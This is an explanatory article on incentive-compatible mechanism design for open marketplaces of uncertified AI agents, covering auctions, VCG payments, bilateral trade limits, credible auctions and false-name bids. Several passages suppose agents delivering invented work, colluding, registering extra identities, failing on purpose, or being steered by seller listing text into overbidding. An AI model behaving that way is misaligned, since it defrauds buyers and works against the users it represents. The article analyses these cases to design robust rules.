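# Incentive-compatible mechanism design for marketplaces of uncertified AI agents

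## Marketplaces open to unknown agents and the promise of truthful rules

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to write rules for participants who know things the rule-maker does not. For example, a seller holding an auction does not know what a painting is worth to each bidder, and a city putting a road out to tender does not know what the work would cost each builder. Neither can count on getting honest answers just by asking. The theory's remedy is to write the rules so that each participant does at least as well by reporting the truth as by misreporting it.

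Software now takes part in markets like these. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) defines AI agents as autonomous software systems that perceive, reason and act in digital environments to achieve someone else's goals, and that can negotiate and move money. An agent's user is the person or firm it acts for. The operator runs the marketplace and applies its rules. Some operators admit only agents that they built or vetted. An open marketplace admits anyone's agents, and most of them will be uncertified, meaning that no trusted body has given assurance about their objectives, competence or conduct.

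Most uncertified agents may be sound, but the operator cannot tell them from honest agents that do poor work or capable ones that quietly favour their makers. It therefore has to write one set of rules for all of them.

### One task, from search to dispute

A wholesaler with 2,000 scanned invoices might want every line item entered in a table and have its purchasing agent hire another agent for the job on an open marketplace. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the infrastructure for such markets, divides the life of a task into six stages. It calls the hiring agent the requester and the hired agent the provider.

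The first stage is discovery. The requester searches a registry for agents that advertise data extraction and finds, say, forty. Each has an identifier, a description by its maker, and perhaps some ratings.

During negotiation, the two sides agree on the price, the deadline and what counts as a finished table. The requester may haggle with one provider or take bids from all forty. Each provider knows roughly what the computing for the job would cost it, and has no obvious reason to reveal that figure.

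The provider then executes the task by reading the invoices and filling in the table. This gives it access to the wholesaler's purchase prices, and the requester may be unable to tell whether the provider ran the large model it advertised or a cheap one.

An evaluator, which can be a person, a program or a model, judges whether the delivered work meets the agreed terms. Some checks are mechanical, such as whether the line items add up to the invoice total. But a misread product code does not change the total, so the evaluator can catch it only by checking the scan.

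The requester has already put the price into escrow, where neither side can withdraw it alone. If the evaluator approves the table, the escrow pays the provider. Otherwise, the requester gets the money back. If the marketplace allows disputes, either side can contest the result. The outcome goes into the ratings that the next requester will see.

Sun and colleagues' main point is that the wholesaler can pay for a bad table even when every step in this sequence goes exactly as specified. The registry correctly identified the provider, and the escrow correctly released the money on an approval, but there was very little basis for that approval.

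Much of this machinery already exists, though mostly in separate pieces. For discovery, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, proposes three public registries, for identities, ratings and independent checks of work. For payment, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase created x402, a protocol that builds on the "Payment Required" response code for web servers. Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* explains that this code lacked a standard format that a program could act on. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched a governing body for x402 in July 2026, with 40 members.

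The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) handles the user's consent through two signed mandates, one setting what the agent may buy and the other how it may pay (*Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*). For instance, a user can instruct the agent to buy a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for open standards (*We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*), and released a version that lets agents pay while the user is away.

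*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), another Ethereum draft, specifies an escrow arrangement for jobs. A client locks up the money, a provider submits the work, and a single evaluator, whom the client names at the start, releases the money or sends it back. On 30 June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched the beta of OKX AI, which combines listing, hiring and payment in one marketplace. A company representative compared it to the freelance site Upwork in The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026).

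### What registration and payment records prove

None of these records certifies an agent. An owner can register an agent under ERC-8004 with a single contract call and add its description later. The registry ties that description to an identity, but according to Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, the standard "cannot cryptographically guarantee that advertised capabilities are functional and non-malicious". Separate registrations can also belong to the same owner. According to the same text, someone can still inflate a fake agent's ratings with many invented reviewers.

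A signed mandate is stronger evidence, but it is evidence about the payer, not the work. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes mandates as capturing what a user has authorised an agent to do. That helps a merchant or bank if someone later contests the charge. The invoice table can be nonsense even if every signature is valid. Sun and colleagues, who compare twelve systems and standards, note that AP2 and x402 both authorise payment without establishing that the work conforms to the terms.

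ERC-8183 goes further by holding payment until an evaluator gives a verdict, but the verdict is only as reliable as the evaluator. Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject arbitrarily, and their draft has no appeal procedure.

An operator could respond by certifying every agent, but this would be slow and would exclude most of the agents the market was meant for. Mechanism design is attractive here because it does not require certification. Its standard models assume that participants are strangers who will lie whenever they benefit from it. If the rules ensure that agents do not benefit from lying, the operator does not need to know who they are or whether their makers meant well.

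### Types, mechanisms and truthful reporting

A participant's type is its private information, such as what the invoice job would cost a provider, how many errors the provider would make, or how much the wholesaler values having the table by Friday. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' messages into an allocation (who does which job, who gets which good) and payments. Utility is the quantity a participant tries to maximize. In most auction theory, a buyer's utility is the value it receives minus the money it pays, and a provider's utility is the money it receives minus its cost.

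A mechanism is incentive compatible, or truthful, when reporting one's true type is a best choice. The two standard versions of this definition differ in what they assume about the other participants' reports. Let *t* be a participant's true type, *s* any other type it might report, and *r* the reports of everybody else. Let *u*(*s*, *r*; *t*) be the utility a participant of type *t* gets from reporting *s* when the others report *r*.

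The mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive compatible if

*u*(*t*, *r*; *t*) ≥ *u*(*s*, *r*; *t*) for every *t*, every *s* and every *r*.

Under a truthful rule, a participant does at least as well by telling the truth as by lying, whether or not its rivals act sensibly, so it doesn't need to predict what they will do.

Bayesian incentive compatibility asks for less. The others' types now come from a known probability distribution, the others report them truthfully, and the inequality has to hold only on average:

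E[*u*(*t*, *r*; *t*)] ≥ E[*u*(*s*, *r*; *t*)] for every *t* and every *s*.

Here a participant has to be right about the distribution, and right that the others are honest, before honesty is its own best choice.

To be useful, a truthful mechanism must also meet two other conditions. Individual rationality means that participants are no worse off taking part than staying out. For agent markets, Sun and colleagues include execution costs, penalties and the risk of nonpayment in that comparison, so a price that looks generous may still be too low. Weak budget balance means that the mechanism takes in at least as much money as it pays out, which their version requires only on average.

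Prices that encourage truthful reports can make the marketplace operator lose money. Suppose a buyer values a job at 60 and the only provider can do it for 40. One way to keep both honest is to charge the buyer 40, the lowest value it could have reported and still got the trade, and to pay the provider 60, the highest cost it could have reported. Neither can then change its own price by lying, but the operator loses 20 on the deal.

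### Why a bidder in a second-price auction should bid its value

The second-price auction is the standard example of a dominant-strategy mechanism. An operator sells one item, such as an hour on a reserved cluster of processors. Every bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose an agent's user values the hour at 60, and let *m* be the highest rival bid. The agent does not know *m* and cannot change it. Its bid determines only whether it wins, because if it wins, it pays *m* regardless of what it bid. There are three cases.

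| Highest rival bid | Result of bidding 60 | Result of any other bid |
|---|---|---|
| *m* = 45 (below the value) | Wins, pays 45, gains 15 | Above 45: the same gain of 15. Below 45: loses the auction, gains 0 |
| *m* = 75 (above the value) | Loses the auction, gains 0 | Below 75: the same 0. Above 75: wins, pays 75, ends up 15 down |
| *m* = 60 (equal to the value) | Gains 0, whether it wins or not | Gains 0, whether it wins or not |

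A bid that ties with *m* leads to one of the results already in its row, depending on how the operator breaks ties. So no bid ever beats 60. The same argument holds for any value *v*, because winning is profitable exactly when *v* is greater than *m*, and a bid of *v* wins in exactly those cases. A truthful bidder also never pays more than its value, so the mechanism is individually rational.

By the theorem, bidding 60 is never worse than any other bid, but it is not always better. Against a rival bid of 45, a bid of 500 earns the same 15. An agent that has only faced rival bids below 60 will have no evidence that bidding 500 is worse.

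The auction also works in reverse, for hiring. If three providers ask 40, 55 and 70 for the invoice job, the lowest bidder gets the job and receives the second-lowest price, 55. The same three cases show that each provider does best by asking for its true cost.

In the bidding that Crapis and colleagues sketch for ERC-8183, by contrast, providers sign their bids, the client picks one, and an add-on contract holds the client to that provider's own price. This protects the provider against a client that later claims a lower figure. But a provider whose cost is 40 makes no profit by bidding 40, so it will bid higher, by an amount that depends on what it guesses the others will bid. The bids therefore no longer reveal the providers' costs, and the provider with the lowest cost can lose the job by guessing badly.

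### The revelation principle

An operator can't achieve a better equilibrium outcome with rules that lead participants to shade their reports than with a truthful mechanism. This follows from the revelation principle: if a mechanism produces an outcome in equilibrium, with every participant playing its best strategy given the others', then there is also a mechanism that asks participants for their types, makes truthful answers an equilibrium, and produces the same outcome.

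For example, suppose two bidders compete for an item, the winner pays its own bid, and each bidder's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. If the rival bids half its value, a bid of *b* (up to 50) wins with probability 2*b*/100. A bidder with value *v* then has an expected gain of (*v* − *b*) × 2*b*/100, which is largest at *b* = *v*/2. Each bidder's best reply to a rival that bids half its value is to do the same, so both bid 50 per cent below their value.

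The operator can instead do the shading itself, by asking each bidder for its value and entering half of that value as the bid. A bidder with value 60 who reports 60 wins with probability 0.6 and pays 30, for an expected gain of 18. If it reports 40, it wins less often and pays 20, for an expected gain of 16. Reporting 80 also gives an expected gain of 16. Telling the truth is now best, and the item goes to the same bidder at the same price as before.

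The general proof uses the same argument in symbols. Let σ(*t*) be what a participant of type *t* plays in the equilibrium of the old mechanism. The new mechanism computes σ for each reported type and applies the old rules to the results. Suppose a participant of type *t* could gain by reporting *s*. Then it could have gained in the old mechanism by playing σ(*s*) instead of σ(*t*) against the same opponents. But σ(*t*) was already its best strategy there, so it cannot gain. If the old strategies were dominant, the argument holds whatever the opponents play, and the new mechanism is truthful in dominant strategies.

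This lets a designer consider only truthful mechanisms, because if none of them achieves a goal, no mechanism does.

However, this truthfulness depends on the other agents following the equilibrium too. In the half-price auction, an agent with a value of 60 that discovers its rival always reports 10 should report 11, pay 5.50 and keep 54.50, instead of reporting truthfully and keeping 30. In a second-price auction, the same discovery would not help it. The operator also had to know the distribution of values to set the payment at half the report, and the new mechanism may have other equilibria in which agents lie.

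A direct mechanism for hiring across a hundred kinds of task requires every participant to report a hundred numbers. People do not write out that many, but agents might. Shahidi and colleagues argue that agents make it easier to elicit preferences, enforce commitments and verify identity, and so make feasible at scale some mechanisms that were previously attractive only in theory.

### What the proofs take for granted

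The three-case proof was short partly because it left seven things unsaid.

Truthful bidding is optimal in a second-price auction when the bidder's utility is value minus price. An agent whose training rewarded winning auctions has a different utility. If its user values an item at 60, the agent still succeeds by its own measure when it bids 80 against a rival's 75, but the user pays 75 and loses 15. The value of 60 may also be wrong before the bidding starts. Shahidi and colleagues point out that users cannot fully state what they want and that agents misread what users do state. They expect better models to reduce the misreading, while the first problem may persist.

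The proof assumes that the bidder plays rationally. It establishes which bid is best, but only experiments can determine whether a given language model submits that bid.

So far, each participant has had only one identity. In a sale of a single item, a bidder gains nothing by entering twice, since its second bid can only raise the price it pays. The seller, however, can gain by entering a false bid of 58, which raises the price from 45 to 58. When several goods or tasks are offered together, bidders can also profit from extra identities, which are easy to create in an open registry.

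The theorem does not cover coalitions, because it varies one participant's bid while holding the others fixed. If the bidders with values of 60 and 45 are the only two in the auction and agree that the second will stay away, the price falls from 45 to zero and they have 45 to share. Sun and colleagues describe a similar limit for auctions that withstand false names. Those results cover a single participant, however many identities it has, but not separate participants acting together.

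The reverse auction example assumed that somebody could check the work. Suppose nobody can, and a fourth provider joins the three who asked for 40, 55 and 70. It plans to return a table of invented figures, which costs it 2 to produce. It truthfully asks for 2, wins, is paid 40 and keeps 38. The mechanism has correctly selected the provider with the lowest cost, but that provider doesn't do the job. Of the seven assumptions, this one probably does the most harm when it fails in a market for services, because the better the auction is at finding low bids, the more reliably it selects such a provider.

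The operator followed its own rules, but with sealed bids of 60 and 45, it could have told the winner that the second-highest bid was 59, and the winner could not have checked. Whoever collects the bids can do this. In the ERC-8183 sketch, the client collects them off the blockchain. The client pays the winner its own bid, so the payment doesn't depend on the losing bids. In a second-price version it would, and the client could misstate them.

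The example also assumed that the bidder's value stayed at 60 while it read what the others had written. A human bidder can also fall for a sales pitch, but an agent built on a language model reads the seller's listing as text, through the same channel as its user's instructions. If the wording of the listing raises the agent's bid from 60 to 80 and a rival has bid 75, the agent wins at 75 and its user loses 15. Sun and colleagues point out that truthful bidding is still dominant in that auction, and that the error occurs earlier, when the agent turns its user's value into a bid. A signature on the payment doesn't prevent this error, because it protects the terms only after the agent has decided on them.

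## Choosing who does the work and what they are paid

The standards for agent commerce cover identity, escrow and payment, but none determines which agent gets the job. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, calls allocation the missing layer. A reverse auction can fill this gap by giving the job to the lowest bidder, which works if every provider would deliver the same output, such as an identical table of invoices. But providers usually differ in quality as well as cost.

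### Buying on value as well as price

Suppose agents A, B and C would deliver tables worth 100, 80 and 70 to the wholesaler. The operator knows these values but not the agents' costs, which are 60, 50 and 45.

| Agent | Value of its table | Cost | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| B | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| C | 70 | 45 | 25 |

An auction that hires the lowest bidder would choose C, for a total gain of 25. Hiring A would produce 40.

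The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule chooses agent A. It is named after three economists whose contributions Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, dates to between 1961 and 1973. *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning* (2026) describes the version for buying a task. The operator scores each agent by subtracting its bid from the value of its work. The agent with the highest score wins the job, unless every score is negative. The winner is paid *v* − *H*, where *v* is the value of its work and *H* is the highest rival score, or zero if no rival has a positive score.

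If all three bid their costs, A wins and receives 100 − 30 = 70. It earns 10, and the wholesaler keeps 30. The payment of 70 is also the highest bid A could have won with, so A's own bid does not affect it. Bidding 65 would leave A with the same 70, and bidding 75 would lose the job. The argument for truthful bidding is the same as in the second-price auction.

A's profit of 10 equals what it adds to the total gain, which is 40 with A and 30 without it. Under this rule, each agent earns its own contribution to the total, so it wants whatever makes the total largest. VCG is one of the Groves mechanisms, which give each participant the sum of everybody else's gains plus an amount that its own report cannot affect. According to *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (2012), all Groves mechanisms are efficient and truthful in dominant strategies, and for several kinds of decision no other payment rule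 has both properties. An operator that insists on both therefore has little freedom in setting prices.

An operator might care more about the wholesaler's bill than about the total gain. *Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a rule for this goal, called Star, for buying model calls from competing providers. Star replaces each reported cost *c* with a "virtual cost", which adds an allowance for the profit a provider can make because its cost is private. The standard formula is *c* + *F*(*c*)/*f*(*c*), where *F*(*c*) is the probability that a provider's cost is at most *c* and *f* is the corresponding density. A provider that reports a higher cost never gets more work. It is paid its reported cost for the work it gets, plus the sum, over all higher reports, of the work it would still have got. For a single job, this is again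 the threshold price. A would get 60, plus 10 because it would still win with any report between 60 and 70.

Reducing what the wholesaler pays can leave worthwhile jobs undone. If costs are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, the virtual cost is 2*c*, and A, B and C all score −20. A wholesaler free to hire nobody would do so and forgo a gain of 40, because the savings outweigh the lost jobs over all the costs the agents might have had. Star also needs a correct probability distribution for each provider's cost to guarantee the lowest expected payment. VCG doesn't need this distribution, which an operator has no records to estimate for new agents.

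### When agents describe their own quality

The operator is unlikely to know what a newcomer's table will be worth, either. If it asks each agent to report its quality along with its cost, and puts both into the same formula, C could claim that its table is worth 200. C's score would rise to 155, and it would win and receive 200 − 40 = 160 for work that costs it 45. C would make a profit of 115, and the wholesaler would pay 160 for a table worth 70.

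A gains nothing by exaggerating its cost because its own bid is not used to calculate its payment. Its quality claim is used, and changes the payment one for one. Another difference is that C's cost matters only to C, while C's quality determines what the wholesaler gets.

The remedy is to use the claims only to choose the winner, and to base the winner's payment on the value it delivers. C still wins by claiming 200, but it now receives 70 − 40 = 30 and loses 15 after paying its cost of 45. An honest A still receives 70. In general, the winner's profit is *v* − *c* − *H*, where *v* is the realised value, *c* is the true cost and *H* is the best rival score. This is positive exactly when the winner's true score, *v* − *c*, exceeds *H*, so an agent profits from the job only if an honest report would have won it.

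All of this depends on somebody observing that C's table is worth 70. An escrow that releases the whole price on approval does not measure this, because an evaluator that only passes or fails the table would pass C's and release 160. The wholesaler knows more, but it has a reason to lie, because it would owe A only 25 if it declared that A's table was worth 55. It is a separate and harder problem to decide who should measure the value and why anyone should believe them.

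### Agents that may fail

An agent often cannot guarantee success. *Fault tolerant mechanism design* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2008) studies agents that privately know both their cost and their probability of success. If a marketplace hires the agent that reports the highest probability and pays it a fixed sum for succeeding, every agent will claim to be certain of success when attempting the job costs nothing. The VCG formula also encourages exaggeration, because a higher claimed probability directly raises the payment.

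Porter and colleagues instead base payment on whether the job succeeds. If success is worth *V* (210 in their example), the job goes to the agent with the highest score, *pV* − *c*, where *p* is its reported probability of success and *c* its reported cost. The winner receives *V* only if it succeeds, and pays the highest rival score either way.

| Agent | Cost | Probability of success | Expected gain |
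|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.5 | 75 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.0 | 110 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.9 | 129 |

Agent 3 wins. It receives 210 − 110 = 100 if it succeeds and pays 110 if it fails, so after its cost of 60 it expects to earn 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 110 − 60 = 19. If agent 1 claimed a success probability of 1, it would win with a score of 180, but it would receive 81 on success, pay 129 on failure, and lose 54 on average.

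The drawback is that the fine can leave an honest agent with a loss. Agent 3 is the best choice for the job, yet it loses 170 one time in ten. Its participation is individually rational only on average, and only if it is indifferent to risk. The operator cannot simply drop the fine. In *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty*, the 2002 conference paper behind the journal article, Porter and colleagues point out that when costs are zero, any rule that never fines anybody leads agents to claim certain success. Raising every payment until nobody can lose would make the bill unacceptable. In an open marketplace, the operator would have to collect the 110 in advance, because the owner of a failed agent can abandon the account instead of paying. That would shut out small developers whose agents are good.

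In the conference paper, Porter and colleagues also consider agents that fail on purpose to save the cost of trying. The same payments deter them. By failing on purpose, Agent 3 would swap an expected gain of 19 for a certain loss of 110. Porter and colleagues leave agents that fail out of malice or irrationality to future work, but an operator admitting uncertified agents would have to expect some of both.

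*Matching Tasks to Agents* (2026) studies the same problem for many agents and many tasks. Its payments are never negative, which removes the need for a deposit. However, it assumes that the agents' types are independent draws from a probability distribution, whereas Porter and colleagues need no distribution.

Jobs made of several parts cause further trouble. Suppose the wholesaler needs one agent to clean up the scans and another to extract the data. The two results together are worth 3 to it, but either alone is worth nothing. Only one agent can do each part, and each has a cost of either 0 or 2. If one agent's cost is 2 and the other's is 0, the job is still worth doing, so an efficient mechanism must hire both and pay the expensive agent at least 2. An agent with a cost of 0 could therefore claim a cost of 2, so it too must get at least 2 for telling the truth. When both costs are 0,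 the wholesaler pays at least 4 for something worth 3. Porter and colleagues prove that no mechanism for such a job can be efficient, truthful in dominant strategies, and acceptable to both the agents and the buyer.

If the second agent cannot start until the first has succeeded, its costs also depend on the first agent's reliability. Truthfulness then holds only in an ex post equilibrium, meaning that honesty is best for each agent whatever the others' types are, provided the others are honest too. Porter and colleagues recover all the other properties in this weaker form if the operator can verify the agents' costs after the work. For software, metered computing bills might come close to allowing this verification, but only if the agent cannot inflate them.

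### Values that depend on what others know

An agent's private information can also change what a job or a good is worth to somebody else. Suppose an operator is selling one archive of scanned documents. Firm X knows from inspecting a sample whether the scans are clean, but firm Y does not. A clean archive is worth 60 to X and 90 to Y, and a poor one 20 to X and 10 to Y. The archive should therefore go to Y if it is clean and to X if it is poor.

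No payments can get X to tell the truth here. Let *p* be the price X pays for the archive if it reports that the archive is poor, and *r* the reward X receives if it reports that the archive is clean and Y gets it. X will report a poor archive honestly only if 20 − *p* is at least *r*, and a clean one only if *r* is at least 60 − *p*. These conditions cannot both hold, because a reward big enough to make X give up an archive it values at 60 will also make it give up one it values at 20.

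Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, avoids this problem by delaying the payments. The operator first allocates the archive based on X's report. The firms then learn what it is worth to them and report that too, and payments are made only after these second reports. X receives whatever value Y reports, less a fixed fee. If the archive is clean, X now gets 90 for telling the truth and 60 for lying; if it is poor, X gets 20 for telling the truth and 10 for lying. X's earnings rise and fall with the total value, as under VCG, so X wants the archive to go to the firm that values it most.

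The design relies on Y's second report, but Y's own payment does not depend on that report, so Y neither gains nor loses by lying about the value. *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (2015) describes this as a weak guarantee of truthfulness in the second stage. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) notes that Mezzetti's mechanism is truthful in ex post equilibrium, which is also weaker than truthfulness in dominant strategies. These guarantees seem weak for a market of strangers, where Y's maker may compete with X's and be happy to have Y report a value of 10 for an archive worth 90.

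Buyers and sellers may also decline to participate. *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values* (Kunimoto and Zhang, 2020) gives an example with one buyer and one seller in which the two-stage Groves mechanism is efficient and truthful but never guarantees that both want to trade.

### When buyer and seller both have secrets

In the VCG example, the wholesaler told the operator its true value for each table, but it would have done better to understate its value for A's. If it had reported 91 instead of 100, A would still have won, with a score of 31 against B's 30, and the wholesaler would have paid 61 instead of 70.

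Getting both sides to report honestly costs the operator money, as in the trade between a buyer with a value of 60 and a provider with a cost of 40, which left the operator 20 short. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that better rules cannot fix this. If a buyer and a seller have private, independent values, each distributed with positive density over an interval, and the two intervals overlap, then no mechanism can be Bayesian incentive compatible, individually rational, and free of outside subsidy while also bringing about every trade in which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's.

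The case where both values are uniform between 0 and 1 shows how much is lost. If every worthwhile trade took place, the expected gain would be 1/6. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, restate the condition that Myerson and Satterthwaite derived for a trading rule to pay for itself. For a buyer with value *b* and a seller with value *s*, it counts each trade not at *b* − *s* but at

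*b* − (1 − *F*(*b*))/*f*(*b*) − *s* − *G*(*s*)/*g*(*s*),

where *F* and *G* are the two cumulative distributions and *f* and *g* their densities. The two fractions stand for the profit that the rule must leave to the buyer and the seller to keep them honest. In the uniform case they are 1 − *b* and *s*, so the expression becomes 2(*b* − *s*) − 1. The condition is that it must average at least zero over all trades, which means that the average gap between *b* and *s* in a completed trade must be at least 1/2. When every worthwhile trade goes ahead, the average gap is only 1/3.

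The operator does best by blocking the trades with the smallest gaps. If it allows only trades with a gap of at least 1/4, the average gap is exactly 1/2, and the expected gain falls to 9/64, about 84 per cent of 1/6.

A familiar form of haggling reaches the same result without a designer. The buyer and seller each name a price in secret, and if the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade halfway between. With values and costs on a scale of 0 to 1, there is an equilibrium in which a buyer with value *b* bids 2*b*/3 + 1/12 and a seller with cost *s* asks 2*s*/3 + 1/4, so they trade only if *b* exceeds *s* by at least 1/4. On a scale of 0 to 100, the buyer with a value of 60 bids 48.33 and the seller with a cost of 40 asks 51.67, so they don't trade, even though a trade would have produced a gain of 20.

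Requiring truthfulness in dominant strategies reduces the gains from trade further. Liu and colleagues cite a result by Hagerty and Rogerson that, for one buyer and one seller, only prices fixed in advance (or drawn at random in advance) are truthful in dominant strategies, individually rational and exactly balanced. In the uniform example, a fixed price of 1/2 gives an expected gain of 1/8, or 75 per cent of the maximum possible. A fixed price is appealing when nobody knows how the other side's agent reasons, because each side only has to decide whether to accept it.

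The loss can be larger for other distributions, but Liu and colleagues prove that the best rule that pays for itself always achieves at least half the possible gain. They also prove that for some distributions it cannot achieve more than half. Earlier work had shown only that the worst case lay between about 0.317 and 0.736 of the possible gain.

The theorem assumes that utility is value minus money, but Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that fully efficient trade becomes possible when the parties are risk-averse enough or their wealth affects their valuations strongly enough. Experiments with software have so far still shown a loss, and *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that even its strongest agents left some gains unrealised. Part of that shortfall may be due to poor bargaining, but the theorem implies that perfect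 bargaining would not have removed all of it.

### Giving up one trade to balance the books

With many buyers and sellers of the same service, the loss is small. McAfee's 1992 double auction, which Aldridge presents as the best-known way around the impossibility, loses at most one trade. The operator ranks buyers from the highest bid down and sellers from the lowest ask up, then counts the pairs that could trade at a gain.

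Suppose four buyers bid 90, 75, 60 and 30, and four providers ask 20, 35, 40 and 70. If the highest bid is paired with the lowest ask, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on, three pairs can gain from trading. The operator tries a price halfway between the fourth pair's bid and ask, (30 + 70)/2 = 50. This lies between the third provider's ask of 40 and the third buyer's bid of 60, so all three pairs trade at 50. None of the six traders can get a better price by lying, because the price comes from the fourth pair's bid and ask.

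If the fourth provider asks 45 instead, the trial price is 37.50, which the third provider would refuse. The operator then drops the third pair and uses their bid and ask as prices, so the two remaining buyers pay 60 each and the two remaining providers receive 40 each. The market loses a trade worth 20 out of a possible 130, and the operator keeps 40. The third buyer could trade by bidding 80, but it would then pay 75 for something it values at 60, because the buyer who bid 75 would become third and set the price.

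The lost trade is always the least valuable of those worth making, and it matters less as the market grows. Gresik and Satterthwaite show in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency* that the expected inefficiency of optimally designed mechanisms falls as traders join. An operator that matches thousands of requests for standard data extraction can therefore get honest bids and balance its books while losing little of the gains from trade. For an unusual job that only one agent can do, Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility result still applies. McAfee's auction also treats the providers' services as interchangeable, so it does not protect against a provider that asks 20 because its table is worthless.

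Laboratory markets suggest that ordinary trading rules work better than theory predicts. Aldridge describes an experiment by Gode and Sunder (1993) in which programs that bid at random came close to the efficiency of human traders, though only when a budget constraint stopped them from trading at a loss. This is encouraging about unsophisticated agents, but there is no assurance that the maker of an uncertified agent built in such a constraint.

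### An operator that invents a bid

The analysis so far assumes that the operator follows its own rules, but an operator that keeps whatever it saves on the hire has a reason to break them. Suppose A has bid 60 and should be paid 70 under VCG, because B's score is 30. The operator tells A that B bid 41, which would give B a score of 39, and pays A 61. A sees only its own bid and its payment, and both are consistent with the rules. Once A expects this, it starts to bid above its cost, because bidding its cost would earn it almost no profit, and the mechanism is no longer truthful in practice.

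Akbarpour and Li (2020) call an auction credible if the operator does best by following the rules, even when it talks to each bidder privately and can get away with any departure that no single bidder could detect. They study revenue-maximizing auctions in which only winners pay and the bidders' values are independent draws from one distribution. Such an auction can have any two of the following properties, but not all three: it takes a single round of sealed bids, it is truthful in dominant strategies, and it is credible. The second-price auction has the first two, so it is not credible.

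A first-price auction is credible and needs only one round, but bidders shade their bids. *Very Credible Auction* (2026) explains that the operator gains nothing by cheating as long as the winner can hold it to the winning bid. It also argues that winners probably won't insist on that price. For example, a buyer that values an item at 60 and bid 30 will still take it if the operator then demands 45. A contract that binds the operator to the signed bid, like the add-on Crapis and colleagues sketch for ERC-8183, would answer this objection.

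An ascending auction is truthful and credible, but takes many rounds. The price rises until only one bidder is left. The operator could pretend that a rival is still in, but it does not know when the real bidder will quit. Suppose values are uniform between 0 and 100, the item is worth nothing to the operator, and the last rival leaves at 55. Selling now brings in 55. Faking bids up to 65 brings in 65 only if the remaining bidder's value is at least 65, which has a probability of 35/45, so the operator would average about 51. Faking bids raises expected revenue only while the price is below 50, and the optimal auction already starts at a reserve price of 50.

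According to *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025), the optimal ascending auction also withstands secret deals between the operator and a bidder, while a first-price auction may not. Its many rounds are tedious for people, but software can answer a hundred price offers in a few seconds, so this way out of the trilemma may be least burdensome in agent markets.

### Having the participants run the mechanism

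The agents could instead compute the result among themselves, without a central operator, but this gives them new ways to cheat. If A's bid reaches the others through B, B can change it from 60 to 75. A's score then falls to 25, so B wins with 30 and receives 80 − 25 = 55 for work that costs it 50. B could also pass the bid on correctly and then falsify the calculation.

In the early 2000s, the computer scientists Shneidman and Parkes extended incentive compatibility from reports to everything a participant does. A distributed mechanism is faithful if each participant does best by reporting its type truthfully, passing on messages unaltered and carrying out its share of the computation as specified. Their main tools are giving each calculation to several participants, keeping participants away from calculations in which they have a stake, and penalising results that don't match.

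In the hiring example, the agents would sign their bids so B could not alter A's. B and C would each compute what A is owed, and a simple payment program would compare their answers. If both get 70, A receives 70. If B gets 61 and C gets 70, the program withholds the payment, orders a recalculation and fines whoever was wrong. *A System for Distributed Mechanisms* (2007) describes a working implementation in Java in which every player repeats the whole computation. The repetition also lets the other players finish if some players' processes crash.

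Faithfulness is weaker than the dominant-strategy guarantee that VCG offers under a trusted operator. Shneidman and Parkes define it in ex post equilibrium, so behaving well is a best choice for each participant only if the others behave well too. If C has already submitted 61, an honest result from B causes the mismatch, and B may do better to submit 61 as well. B and C could also be two registrations of one owner, in which case matching results would not be evidence that either computed honestly.

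Participants who repeat the computation also cannot tell a real bid from a planted one. The wholesaler could register its own provider and have it sign a bid that scores 39. Every honest participant would then correctly calculate that A is owed 61. False bids of this kind long predate AI agents, and *Identity-Compatible Auctions* (2025) mentions litigation accusing Google of something similar in its advertising auctions.

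## Participants with several identities and agreed coalitions

Bidders and providers can register extra identities as easily as a buyer can, and software has made this much less work. A person running ten accounts has to write ten profiles and answer ten sets of messages, while the owner of an agent can copy the program and register each copy. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, already considered bids made under extra identities very difficult to detect when an extra identity meant an extra email address.

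Ordinary truthfulness does not cover participants with several identities, because it holds everyone else's reports fixed, and a participant using a false name submits some of those reports itself. Yokoo and colleagues therefore use a stronger definition, in which a rule is false-name-proof if each participant's dominant strategy is to report its true type under one identity and leave any others unused. In their model, participants can invent identities but cannot use anyone else's, and nobody else knows which identities belong to the same participant.

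### How one bidder wins as two

Suppose an operator is selling two reserved hours on a cluster of processors, and bidders can ask for either hour or both. A lab needs both hours for one long computation and values the pair at 8. A studio also needs both and values the pair at 7. A single hour is worth nothing to either bidder. If they bid honestly under VCG, the lab wins and pays 7.

The studio could instead register two identities and have each bid 7 for a different hour. These bids add up to 14, which beats the lab's 8, so both identities win. Each pays the lowest bid that would still have won, which is 1 because the other identity bid 7. The studio gets both hours for 2 and gains 5. The total value falls from 8 to 7, and the operator's revenue falls from 7 to 2.

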